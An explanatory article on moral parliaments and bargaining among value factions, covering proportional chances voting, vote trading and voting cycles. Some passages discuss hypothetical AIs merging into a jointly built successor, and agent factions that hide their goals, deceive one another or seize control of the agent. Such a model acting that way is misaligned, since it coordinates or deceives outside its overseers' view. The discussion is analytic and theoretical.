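# Moral parliaments and internal bargaining in agents that combine several value systems

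## What it means to treat one agent as a parliament of goals

A moral parliament is a model of how a person should decide when unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory the person takes seriously has delegates in an imagined assembly, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the assembly decides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the model and developed it with fellow philosopher Toby Ord. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed a similar agent, an AI that two or more earlier AIs build together to act on all their goals at once. In both cases one agent acts for several value systems, or factions. The factions may reach a lasting settlement, or they may bargain again whenever a new decision comes up.

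### Choosing between moral theories

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than facts. Someone can know exactly how farmers raise pigs and still not know whether eating pork is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces the debate over how to act under such uncertainty to a seventeenth-century quarrel between Jansenists, who avoided any act with even a small probability of being wrong, and more permissive Jesuits. Philosophers took it up again in the late twentieth century. Some, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that a person's moral doubts have no bearing on what she ought to do.

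An agent that is unsure which moral theory is right needs a rule for deciding what to do. The simplest is to follow the theory with the highest credence, or degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a case in which this rule goes badly wrong. A person is 90% sure of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare, but divides that belief evenly among ten variants. She gives the remaining 10% to egoism. Each utilitarian variant has only 9%, so under this rule she would follow egoism.

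More refined rules borrow from the theory of choice under ordinary uncertainty. In that theory, a lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. A utility function gives every outcome a number, such that the agent always picks the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) uses the example of a choice between $49 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The toss is worth $50 on average, but a cautious agent may prefer the $49. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.6 for $49 and 1 for $100 would describe that agent, because the toss has an average utility of only 0.5. Multiplying all three utilities by ten would leave the agent's choices the same, so the size of a utility is meaningful only relative to the same agent's other utilities.

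Maximising expected choiceworthiness applies this method to moral theories. Each theory scores the options, and the person chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted average score. Baker imagines someone with one third credence in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, who could tell a lie to avoid minor awkwardness. Telling the truth scores 10 under Kantian ethics and 1 under utilitarianism, while lying scores −100 and 2. The averages are 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie, so she tells the truth, even though she thinks she probably ought to lie.

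Two complaints about this rule motivated the parliament. The first is that the scores need a common scale, and nobody agrees on where it would come from. Dividing the Kantian scores by a thousand leaves every Kantian ranking intact, but lying then wins by about 1.3 to 0.67. Some defenders reply that many theories do share a single scale of choiceworthiness; critics doubt that anything could make such comparisons true. The second complaint is fanaticism, where a theory that the person hardly believes dominates a decision because it attaches enormous stakes to it. On Baker's original figures, telling the truth wins as long as the credence in Kantian ethics exceeds 1 in 111. If the Kantian scores are a thousand times larger, a credence of 1 in 100,000 is enough. Defenders of the rule answer that small chances of vast outcomes cause the same trouble in ordinary gambles, and that any solution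 there will also work here. Baker argues that the available solutions do not carry over.

### Bostrom's parliament

In a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) offered the parliament as "a kind of metaphor" that he and Ord did not think exactly right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for one another's support across a range of issues before they vote. They believe that a lottery over the ballots will decide the outcome, which is meant to stop a bare majority from taking everything. In his example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly but might give some income to research on existential risks, the threats to humanity's survival. She would give nothing if she followed only the theory she finds most probable, and might give nearly everything if she maximised expected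 choiceworthiness and took the utilitarian stakes at face value.

The parliament avoids both complaints because, as Newberry and Ord explain, a theory's power comes from its number of delegates, which depends on credence alone. Nobody has to compare a Kantian wrong with a utilitarian loss. A theory on which every decision is momentous gains no extra power, because its delegates have a limited number of votes to bargain with and must choose where to use them.

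That answer depends on having several decisions to bargain over. An early comment on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalise the idea, describes a case with only one decision, ever. Option A is vastly worse than option B under one theory, but slightly better under another theory that is slightly more probable. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins. For strength of feeling to count, the bargain has to cover many issues and, in practice, extend over time. A delegate who gives way today in return for support next year needs some assurance that next year's delegates will honour the deal.

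Bostrom left this part of the model mostly unspecified. In a follow-up comment, he wrote that he had no rule for setting the agenda, and that he wanted to forbid blackmail among delegates but had not fully specified what that ruled out. Twelve years later, Newberry and Ord's open questions still include when the parliament should meet and when it may repeal its own policies.

### An AI built by other AIs

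The second kind of agent comes from *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a message that the computer engineer Wei Dai sent to a mailing list on advanced AI. Dai first considered two firms that want to cooperate, which can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have the costs of haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side hides what it knows. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds others, because managers and staff have interests of their own. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this last problem. Two AIs would agree on the goals of a third, build it, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each of the original AIs would need to check the new system only once, during construction.

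Dai's first version gave the successor a weighted average of the founders' utility functions, but joint construction does not depend on that design. The founders could agree on any decision procedure, watch each other build it, hand over their resources and shut down. To protect against cheating at the handover, they could write the successor to act exactly as the first founder would have acted if the second founder withholds its assets. All of this assumes a technology for verified joint construction, which Dai's argument does not supply. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later essay, also describes AIs that combine their utility functions and become one agent.

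Founders might agree to merge because each could do better than it would alone. Suppose that each, acting alone, can expect an outcome worth 4 on its own utility scale. A merged agent could bring about outcomes worth 7 to the first founder and 5 to the second, 6 to each, or 5 to the first and 7 to the second. Each of these is a Pareto improvement on staying apart, meaning that at least one party gains and none loses. But none is a Pareto improvement on another, since moving between them always makes one founder worse off. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) defines a bargaining problem as a situation in which everyone can do better than the status quo in more than one way, and the parties have to settle on one of the ways.

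### How far the two cases match

Most parts of the parliament have a counterpart in the merged agent.

| Moral parliament | Merged agent |
|---|---|
| A moral theory | The goals of one founder |
| Credence in the theory | The founder's power in the negotiation |
| Delegates | Voting units, if the founders' design has any |
| The person who is unsure | The new AI that acts |
| Imagined bargaining and voting | The decision procedure that the founders wrote |
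| A stipulated result if talks fail | What each founder could get without merging |

The two cases differ first in what sets the seat shares. In a moral parliament, seats follow the person's credence in each theory, so the egoist delegates should lose seats if the person reads a convincing argument against egoism. In a merged agent, seats reflect what each founder could bring to the merger or withhold from it at the time of the talks. Evidence can't refute the goal of making as many staples as possible, because a goal is not a hypothesis. News about the world may change how the merged agent should make staples, but it gives the agent no reason to care less about them unless the founders wrote one into the terms. A contributor to the Polymath discussion raised the possibility that delegates might insure one another against losing influence when credences change, but set it aside as a complication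 that would get in the way of a clean theory. Founders could include such insurance as an ordinary clause in their contract.

The outside option also differs. In a real negotiation each side knows roughly what it will get if the talks collapse, which limits what it will accept. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that theories in a person's head bargain "only metaphorically", so there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and the modeller has to choose a fallback. Founders do have one. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, describes one AI that wants most of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants staples. If the successor would pursue whichever goal had the better odds, the founder with the worse odds would refuse to merge. But founders lose this fallback at the handover, when they shut down and the successor takes over their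 assets, so the threat to walk away that shaped the terms can no longer protect them.

The parties to a bargain within one agent can also differ from those in a bargain between separate AIs. A person can give some credence to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good, whereas an AI indifferent to everything would be unlikely to join a negotiation. Greaves notes in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that including even one such theory leaves a standard bargaining model giving almost no guidance. No deal gives that theory any gain, so a rule that multiplies the parties' gains returns zero for every option.

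Finally, a philosopher imagining a parliament can stipulate that the delegates never use blackmail or never learn how the votes are counted. The second stipulation fails for founders who inspect the successor's code line by line, because they will know how it counts the votes.

### Three senses of "faction"

Whether a faction can reopen anything depends on what a faction is, and the literature uses the idea in three ways.

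On the descriptive reading, factions are a way of summarising an agent's choices, which look to an observer like a compromise between two sets of goals. Utility functions are usually summaries of this kind too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a utility function exists whenever choices (or judgments of what is permissible) have a certain structure, and that its existence implies nothing further about what lies behind them. An agent described this way may do no internal bargaining. Saying that its factions reopened a settlement would only mean that its later choices no longer fit the compromise that described its earlier ones.

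On the procedural reading, the agent actually runs a parliament. A person works through what the delegates would say before deciding, or a program computes the result of a vote. Newberry and Ord think the model may work better as a practical method than as a definition of the right choice. The delegates can make only the moves the procedure allows. They reopen a matter only if the rules call for a new session, however badly one of them has fared.

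On the component reading, which makes the strongest claim, factions are working parts of the agent, each with some control over the agent's behavior and some ability to pursue its own ends. Sotala (2017), in *The parliamentary model as the correct ethical model*, describes his own mind in these terms. When he considered having children, several parts of him had mild ethical doubts and one part wanted them badly; the others gave way in return for its support on other issues. He also recalls a utilitarian faction that tried to force its will on the rest until it was overthrown, after which he felt much better. One man's introspection is weak evidence about how brains work, and weaker evidence about whether trained neural networks contain anything similar. But if an agent did contain parts like these, they could hide what they want, refuse to cooperate or seize control, whatever the official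 procedure was.

### What would count as a lasting settlement

A settlement is an agreement among factions on how to make present and future decisions. Three tests together give a reasonable idea of whether a settlement will last.

A settlement passes the **coalition test** if no group of factions that is able to change it wants to. Whether it passes can depend more on the rule for changing it than on how fair its terms are. Suppose three factions with equal seats share 90 units of resources, and any two of them can vote for a new division. If each has 30, two can combine and take 45 apiece. Every other division fails too, because some faction always holds something that the other two could take and share. But if all three must consent to any change, every division that uses all 90 units passes, including one that gives everything to a single faction.

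A settlement passes the **information test** if it still holds after the factions learn more. For example, the paperclip and staple founders might agree to toss a coin and pursue the winner's goal. Before the toss, each has an even chance, which may be better than either could expect from a war. Once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing to gain from keeping the agreement. If the loser can still reopen the matter, the settlement fails the test because it depended on neither faction knowing who would win.

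A settlement passes the **sequence test** if no other sequence of decisions open to the agent would have been better for every faction. For example, an agent might have two factions, A and B, and two decisions to make. Winning the first decision is worth 1 to A and 10 to B, each on its own scale, and winning the second is worth 10 to A and 1 to B. If A wins the first and B wins the second, each gets 1, when each could have had 10. Newberry and Ord concede that a moral parliament can produce this kind of result when it takes decisions one at a time. If a settlement fails the test, all the factions share a reason to replace it.

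None of the three tests measures fairness. A merged agent passes all of them if one founder's goals govern everything and no other faction can alter the code. Not every test applies to all three senses of "faction". When factions are only a way of describing the agent, no coalition exists that could act, so the coalition test does not apply. The sequence test still does, because it depends only on the agent's choices.

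## Voting by proportional chances

Under most familiar voting rules, a faction with 51% of the seats can decide everything. Newberry and Ord recommend a rule that denies it this power, which they call proportional chances voting. It has four steps:

1. Credence sets the number of seats. In a parliament of 100, a credence of 40% gives 40 delegates. Credences with fractions of a percent call for a larger parliament.
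2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to vote for a compromise.
3. Each delegate casts one ballot on each motion, for a single option.
4. A lottery picks the winner. An option with 30 of the 100 ballots has a 30% chance.

The last step resembles an older rule called random dictatorship, which picks one voter by lot and adopts that voter's favourite option. Drawing one ballot at random gives each option a chance equal to its share of the ballots, so the two methods produce the same probabilities. Newberry and Ord avoid the name because their delegates bargain first, and the winning option may be a compromise that was nobody's favourite.

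The lottery gives small factions something to bargain with. Ten delegates out of 100 can give an option a 10% chance of winning, so a faction of 60 has a reason to offer them a compromise that both would accept. If the option with the most votes simply won, the 60 would gain nothing by bargaining with them.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the rule with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of people, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, Animal Welfare counts all animals, and No Pork forbids eating pork.

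| View | Seats | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Curry |
| No Pork | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira followed the view she finds most probable, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They grant, however, that the example is too loosely specified for a formal verdict.

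Their verdict seems to depend on trading votes on matters other than the dinner. Curry is the worst of the three dishes for Human Welfare, since Kira would enjoy it least. If the talks fail, its 40 delegates can still give pork pie a 40% chance, and they would prefer that lottery to a certain curry. They might accept curry in return for a few votes on another matter, because little human welfare depends on one meal. But if this were the only decision, linguine would be the likelier deal. The No Pork delegates don't mind whether Kira eats linguine or curry, so they could offer to vote for linguine if the Human Welfare delegates did the same. Suppose the Human Welfare delegates value pork pie at 1, linguine at 0.8 and curry at 0. If there is no deal and the No Pork delegates vote for curry, the Human Welfare delegates can expect 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64. With the deal, linguine gets 90 ballots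 and they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

### A compromise in numbers

A smaller example shows more exactly when the rule produces a compromise. Factions A and B must choose among three options. Option a is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, option b is worth 0.7 to each, and option c is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. The table gives the expected payoffs to A and B, in that order.

| How the vote goes | 60/40 seats | 80/20 seats |
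|---|---|---|
| Each faction backs its favourite, most votes wins | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Each faction backs its favourite, lottery decides | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| All delegates back b | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Half the ballots for a and half for b, lottery decides | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.35 |

When the seats are split 60/40, both factions prefer b to the lottery they would face without a deal. When the split is 80/20, A can expect 0.8 without a deal, so it refuses to back b outright.

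The factions can still strike a partial bargain. Let *t* be the fraction of ballots for *a*, with the rest for *b*. A expects *t* + 0.7(1 − *t*), which is more than 0.8 when *t* is above 1/3. B expects 0.7(1 − *t*), which is more than 0.2 when *t* is below 5/7. In a parliament of 100, both factions gain from any deal that gives between 34 and 71 ballots to *a*. At 34 ballots, A gains almost nothing and B's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.46. At 71 ballots, A expects 0.91 and B barely gains.

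The voting rule does not determine a point in this range. The same is true with 60/40 seats, where A could insist on 42 ballots for a and still leave B slightly better off than with no deal. Predicting the terms requires a theory of how bargainers divide a surplus, such as the Nash bargaining solution.

The surplus depends on how much the factions value the compromise, b. If b were worth less than 0.5 to each faction, no division of the ballots could make both better off than the plain lottery, so they would have no reason to bargain.

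### Honest ballots and broken promises

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn voters' rankings into a probability for each option. One of his examples is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. A voter has no reason to lie under this rule, because her ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she wants her real favourite at the top. Gibbard showed that, with at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules that never select an option when everyone prefers some other one are lotteries over dictators.

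This result is less useful to a parliament than it appears, because an honest ballot names the voter's favourite, while a compromise requires delegates to vote for something else. Suppose the factions in the 60/40 example promise to back b, but each can still vote as it likes. A faction that breaks its promise votes for its own favourite.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
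| A keeps its promise | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.42, 0.82 |
| A breaks its promise | 0.88, 0.28 | 0.6, 0.4 |

Factions A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by breaking its promise, whatever the other does, but if both break their promises, both end up worse off than if they had kept them. The hat rule is strategy-proof because backing one's favourite is always best, and this same feature undermines the deal.

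Gibbard proved that the conflict is general. If a strategy-proof rule for three or more options also guarantees that no other lottery would be better for everyone, then a single voter must be dictator. His proof uses a case like this one, in which every voter prefers getting a middle option for sure to the lottery over favourites.

His main theorem also assumes that voters are never indifferent between options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to voters with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness. Kira's No Pork delegates have such a tie and a motive to hide it, because their offer to Human Welfare works only if Human Welfare believes that No Pork would otherwise vote for curry.

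Negotiation gives delegates further reasons to lie. In the 60/40 example, A could claim that b is worth only 0.55 to it, less than the 0.6 it expects from the lottery. It could then demand 40 ballots for a in return for its support. B might accept, because it would get 0.42 rather than the 0.4 it expects from the lottery. A would really get 0.82, rather than the 0.7 it would get from b alone. Newberry and Ord would rule out such problems by stipulation. Founders can't do that, although they might catch this particular lie by reading each other's goals in the code.

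Conditional votes can remove the incentive to break promises. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, propose that each voter submit two ballots, one for a consensus option and one as a fall-back. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins; otherwise a randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. With 60/40 seats, A can no longer get 0.88 by abandoning b, because doing so triggers the fall-back lottery, where A gets only 0.6. With 80/20 seats, the factions would have to name a suitable lottery between a and b on their consensus ballots.

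A single stubborn delegate can block that consensus. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) therefore introduces MaxParC, a more flexible rule in which voters rate every option from 0 to 100. A voter who rates an option 13 will approve it as long as fewer than 13% of voters do not approve it. The rule then draws one ballot at random and, from the options approved on that ballot, adopts the one with the most approvals overall. If a faction withholds its approval to exploit the other voters, those voters' approval can lapse too.

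Heitzig and Simmons (2020) tested MaxParC on more than 2.5 million simulated decisions in an earlier version of the work, *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. On a scale where a voter's worst option counts as 0% and her favourite as 100%, average satisfaction was 61% under MaxParC, 57% under random dictatorship, and about 67% under plurality and several other majority methods. Entropy, a measure of randomness, was about 60% as high under MaxParC as under random dictatorship. Each decision was simulated separately, so the figures exclude anything that factions could gain by trading votes across decisions.

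### When the lottery is a fiction

A real lottery will sometimes choose an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Bostrom proposed that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord keep this design. In the 60/40 example, fear of the lottery leads all the delegates to vote for b, so b wins without any randomness.

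The method works badly when faction A has 80 seats and faction B has 20, because unless the vote is tied, one faction gets less than it expected to get by refusing to negotiate. Without a deal, A expected 0.8 and B expected 0.2. Any deal that both accept gives option a between 34 and 71 ballots. If option a gets more than 50, it wins for certain and B gets 0. If it gets fewer than 50, option b wins and A gets 0.7.

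The trick can also let a small minority win. For example, ten factions might each hold 8% of the seats and regard option X as a disaster, while an eleventh holds 20% and insists on X. The ten have slightly different favourites. If they believe the lottery is real, they see little point in uniting behind one option, because X would still have a 20% chance. So each backs its own favourite, and X wins with 20% of the vote to 8% for each of the other options, whereas a real lottery would choose X only one time in five. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* includes suggested repairs. One is approval voting, where delegates can support several options at once. Another is to eliminate options in successive rounds, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds.

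The trick fails more completely in a merged agent whose founders have read the code. Once A knows that the option with the most votes wins, it has no reason to accept b, because its 60 votes beat B's 40 and secure option a. If B foresees this before the merger, it will refuse to join without some other protection.

Factions that don't know the rule at first could work it out from experience. Newberry and Ord concede that delegates in a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time. This might not take long, because if A's option has 60% of the ballots in ten separate votes, a fair lottery would let it win all ten only about 0.6% of the time. But a parliament that always reached unanimous compromises would produce no such evidence, because a lottery and a plurality count give the same result when all the ballots agree.

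Founders might preserve the delegates' false belief in the lottery by confining it to a simulation. The merged agent would calculate what delegates who believed in the lottery would agree to, count their imaginary ballots, and carry out the winning option. Both founders would know the real rule. With 60/40 seats, they could read the code, see that it selects b, and sign. With 80/20 seats, B would see that it gets 0.7 or nothing, depending on which side of 50 ballots the simulated deal falls, and the founders would have to negotiate over that directly. The approach may also fail if the factions are working parts of the agent, because they could learn the real rule and respond to that instead.

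### A real lottery or a fixed split

A merged agent could avoid the deception by running a real lottery. Each faction would need a way to check that no other had rigged the draw. For example, they could each commit to a secret number, then reveal and combine the numbers, with a penalty for any faction that refused to reveal its own. The factions would then still have a reason to compromise even if they fully understood the rule.

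An agreement to use proportional chances voting might not survive the draw. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a lottery's merits may look weaker once an unpopular option has won. Suppose A has 60% of the seats, no compromise is available, and c wins. A then has the same motive to reopen the matter as the loser of the founders' coin toss, unless the outcome is a single act that the agent performs at once.

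Using the same kind of lottery to decide whether to reopen a decision would favor the larger faction. Suppose A holds 60% of the seats and B holds 40%. After each draw, the loser may move once to annul it, and the motion passes with a probability equal to the loser's share of the seats. A would then overturn a loss 60% of the time, and B only 40% of the time. If draws continue until a motion fails, A would win about 69% of the time rather than 60%.

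A lottery also gives limited protection against a faction that wants to end the parliament. In the Polymath discussion, a participant in two workshops on the parliamentary model reported that no voting rule they had tried would reliably stop some factions from building a successor that excluded the others. A's 60 votes would be enough to pass such a motion under plurality, and would give it a 60% chance under a real lottery. If the motion failed, A would still have its compromises, worth 0.7 per decision in the example, so the attempt is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 per decision to A, as long as B does not retaliate. Another contributor pointed out that delegates would benefit from agreeing beforehand never to support such motions, but added that some would not sign if they expected a chance to act first.

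Regret matters less when the agent uses the lottery for many small decisions. Heitzig and Simmons observe that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household, but that tossing one for each everyday choice would be more reasonable because the advantages even out. If A has a 60% chance of winning a single decision that settles everything, it has a 40% chance of getting nothing. If it has the same 60% chance in each of 100 independent decisions of equal importance, it will win between 50 and 70 of them about 97% of the time.

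Factions that are dividing money or materials don't need a lottery. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. In a merged agent, A would control 60 units out of 100 and B would control 40. If value is proportional to resources, each faction gets exactly what it would have expected from the lottery, without the risk of losing the draw.

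Otherwise, the split and the lottery differ in value to the factions. If each faction values its first units more than its later ones, both may prefer the split. For instance, if the value of a share is its square root, the split is worth about 0.77 to A and 0.63 to B, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 from a lottery for the whole. But if each faction needs 70 units to build a factory, the split leaves both with nothing useful, and both would prefer the lottery.

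Many decisions can't be split. Kira's No Pork delegates would not accept a pie with only 40% pork. An agent can sometimes divide such decisions over time instead, letting A decide three in every five and B the other two. Heitzig and colleagues mention a related scheme, "Perpetual Voting", which adjusts voters' weights according to how satisfied they have been with earlier results. Turn-taking removes the risk of an unlucky draw, but the faction whose turn comes later still has to trust the other to honour it. That faction may be right to worry if it is in the minority. In an experiment by Heitzig and colleagues with paid online participants, those in the majority strongly preferred majority voting methods.

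## Trading votes between factions

In vote trading, one faction supports another on one issue in return for support on a different issue. Each can then use its influence where it has most at stake, whereas taking turns may not give a faction the decisions it cares about. Political scientists also call this trading logrolling. Miller (1999), in *Logrolling*, traces the word to the American frontier, where neighbours helped one another move logs too heavy for one family.

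In the two decisions from the sequence test, A values winning one at 10 and the other at 1, and B values them the other way round. If A holds 60 seats and B holds 40, then under proportional chances voting without a trade, A expects 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 and B expects 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. If each gives the other all its votes on the decision it cares less about, both get 10. Under majority rule, A would refuse this trade because it would win both decisions anyway, for a total of 11. So under majority rule, a minority has votes worth trading for only if no faction has a majority by itself.

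### A hundred delegates and ten bills

In a hypothetical parliament, 100 delegates vote on ten bills, one after another. A bill needs 51 votes to pass. Each delegate scores the passing of each bill, with failure counted as 0, so a delegate who wants a bill to fail gives it a negative score. The delegates know one another's scores and may negotiate before voting. Faction A has 40 delegates, B has 35 and C has 25, and they score two of the bills as follows.

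| | A (40 seats) | B (35 seats) | C (25 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill 3 | +10 | −1 | −3 |
| Bill 8 | −2 | +9 | −3 |

Without a trade, bill 3 gets 40 votes and bill 8 gets 35, so both fail. If A and B support each other's bills, both pass. A and B each gain 8, and C loses 6.

For the trade to work, A needs only 11 of B's votes to pass bill 3, and B needs only 16 of A's to pass bill 8. Ten votes would be worth nothing to A. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, call votes that change a result pivotal, and point out that each side of a worthwhile trade must give the other some pivotal votes. Because only pivotal votes matter, the link between seat share and power is weaker. Any two of the three factions make a majority, so C, with 25 seats, is as useful a partner as A, with 40. Under a lottery, every extra vote helps, so a faction with more seats always has more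 to trade.

A faction can also waste its influence by trading for the votes of delegates who already agree with it. The model in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) allows for this. It also has an equilibrium in which nobody offers trades, because no voter gains by being the only one to make an offer. Founders who have read each other's goals would at least know which delegates already agree with them.

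The scores assume that the value of one bill does not depend on whether another passes. Economists call preferences with this property separable. Real decisions often break this assumption. For example, a railway to a mine is worth little if the parliament votes against the mine. Most formal results on vote trading rely on separability.

The order of the votes creates a further problem. Bill 3 comes up before bill 8, so B has to keep its promise first. Once bill 3 has passed, A gets 10 if it votes against bill 8 and only 8 if it votes for it as promised. Miller makes the same point about an apple grower and an orange grower who want to swap fruit. If the apples ripen first, the orange grower needs a way to make its promise credible. Voting on both bills simultaneously would not solve this, since each faction would still gain by breaking its promise.

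### A bargain that keeps coming undone

Now suppose that promises do bind once the parliament votes, but the factions can replace one deal with another while negotiating. Three factions with equal seats will vote by majority on two bills, X and Y. The table gives the value of each possible result.

| Result | Faction 1 | Faction 2 | Faction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bill passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
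| Only X passes | +5 | −2 | −4 |
| Only Y passes | −2 | +5 | −4 |
| Both pass | +3 | +3 | −8 |

If every faction votes for what it wants on each bill, X and Y both fail by two votes to one. If factions 1 and 2 instead agree to vote for each other's bills, both pass. Factions 1 and 2 then get 3 each, and faction 3 is worse off.

Faction 3 then offers to vote for X if faction 1 will vote against Y. This deal moves faction 1 from 3 to 5 and cuts faction 3's loss from 8 to 4. Faction 2 has lost the bill it wanted and no longer has a reason to support X, so it proposes to faction 3 that they both vote against X. Neither bill then passes, which moves faction 2 from −2 to 0 and faction 3 from −4 to 0. Factions 1 and 2 are now back where they started, and each would again gain 3 from their first trade.

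All four results fail the coalition test, because some pair of factions always prefers to replace the current one. The agent's action therefore depends on when the talks stop. If they stop at a random point in this cycle, faction 1 can expect about 2.67, faction 2 about 0.33 and faction 3 −4. Factions 1 and 2 would both prefer to commit to their original deal, which gives them 3 each.

Foresight might help, since faction 1 could refuse faction 3's offer if it saw that "only X" would soon be replaced by "neither". But faction 3 can make the mirror-image offer to faction 2, and if faction 2 accepts, faction 1 falls to −2. Faction 1 therefore has to believe that faction 2 is equally far-sighted. If it doubts this, it has a reason to defect first.

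A lottery does not remove the cycle either. Under proportional chances voting, each bill has a one-in-three chance of passing without a deal. The same sequence of deals takes faction 1's expected payoff from 1 to 2, then to 2.67, then back to 1. Every gain and loss is a third as large as before, but the signs are unchanged, so the same pairs of factions want the same deals.

### Why gains from trade lead to cycles

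Cycles of this kind are a version of the Condorcet paradox. Newberry and Ord illustrate it with three theories, each with a credence of one third. The first ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that a majority prefers to each alternative.

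Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect in the moral parliament, because the person's choices between pairs of options don't form a consistent ranking of all three. They also think it is closely tied to one of the parliament's attractions, its resistance to fanaticism. Drawing on Nick Beckstead's work on ordinary uncertainty, they argue that a method must have at least one of three faults: recklessness about small chances of enormous stakes, excessive timidity, or inconsistent rankings of this sort. Avoiding fanaticism may therefore require accepting some cycling.

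A clear majority opposes each of bills X and Y, and the trouble begins only when the factions combine them. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock claimed that vote trading would make majority cycles disappear. Casella and Macé explain how R. E. Park undermined this claim in 1967. If preferences are separable and a combination of results includes a bill decided against the wishes of most voters, a majority would rather reverse that bill and leave everything else alone. The only possible Condorcet winner is therefore the combination that the parliament would reach without trading.

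So if a majority gains from a trade, there is no Condorcet winner. Bernholz (1973), in *Logrolling, Arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, proved this for two yes-or-no issues. A majority dislikes Y, so "only X" beats "both". A majority also dislikes X, so "neither" beats "only X". If factions 1 and 2 gain from their trade, "both" beats "neither", which completes a cycle.

Koehler, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975), went further and argued that the conditions for vote trading and for majority cycles are logically equivalent. The equivalence holds in a three-member parliament deciding two yes-or-no bills, where any two traders form a majority. It can fail with more members, and Miller gives a case with five voters in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977). The scores below reproduce the rankings in his example.

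| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X passes | −1 | +3 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Y passes | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Both pass | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Without a trade, both bills fail by three votes to two. Each is only one vote short, so voters 1 and 2 can pass both by trading votes. But this leaves three of the five voters worse off, and they have enough votes to reject both bills again. No majority would then want to change the result, so trading can change the outcome briefly but does not create a cycle.

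A settlement is therefore most at risk when a trade benefits a majority. Miller's conditions also matter here, because if preferences are not separable and voters simply back the position they like best on each bill, a majority can sometimes gain from a deal even though a Condorcet winner exists. The deal may be how they reach that winner.

### Trades that leave everyone worse off

Riker and Brams (1973) showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that a series of trades can leave every voter worse off, even if each trade benefits the two parties that make it. Casella and Macé work through Riker and Brams's example, which has three voters and six bills.

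| Voter | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Every bill has two supporters, so without trading all six pass and each voter gets 2. Voters 2 and 3 then make a deal that defeats X and Y. Voter 2 gives up a bill worth 2 to stop one worth −4 to it, and voter 3 does the same, so each gains 2. Voter 1, who wanted both bills, loses 6. Voters 1 and 2 then defeat W and Z, and voter 3 loses 6. Voters 1 and 3 then defeat T and V, and voter 2 loses 6. All six bills have now failed, and each voter has gained 2 twice and lost 6 once, which leaves everyone with 0. No pair can improve on this result.

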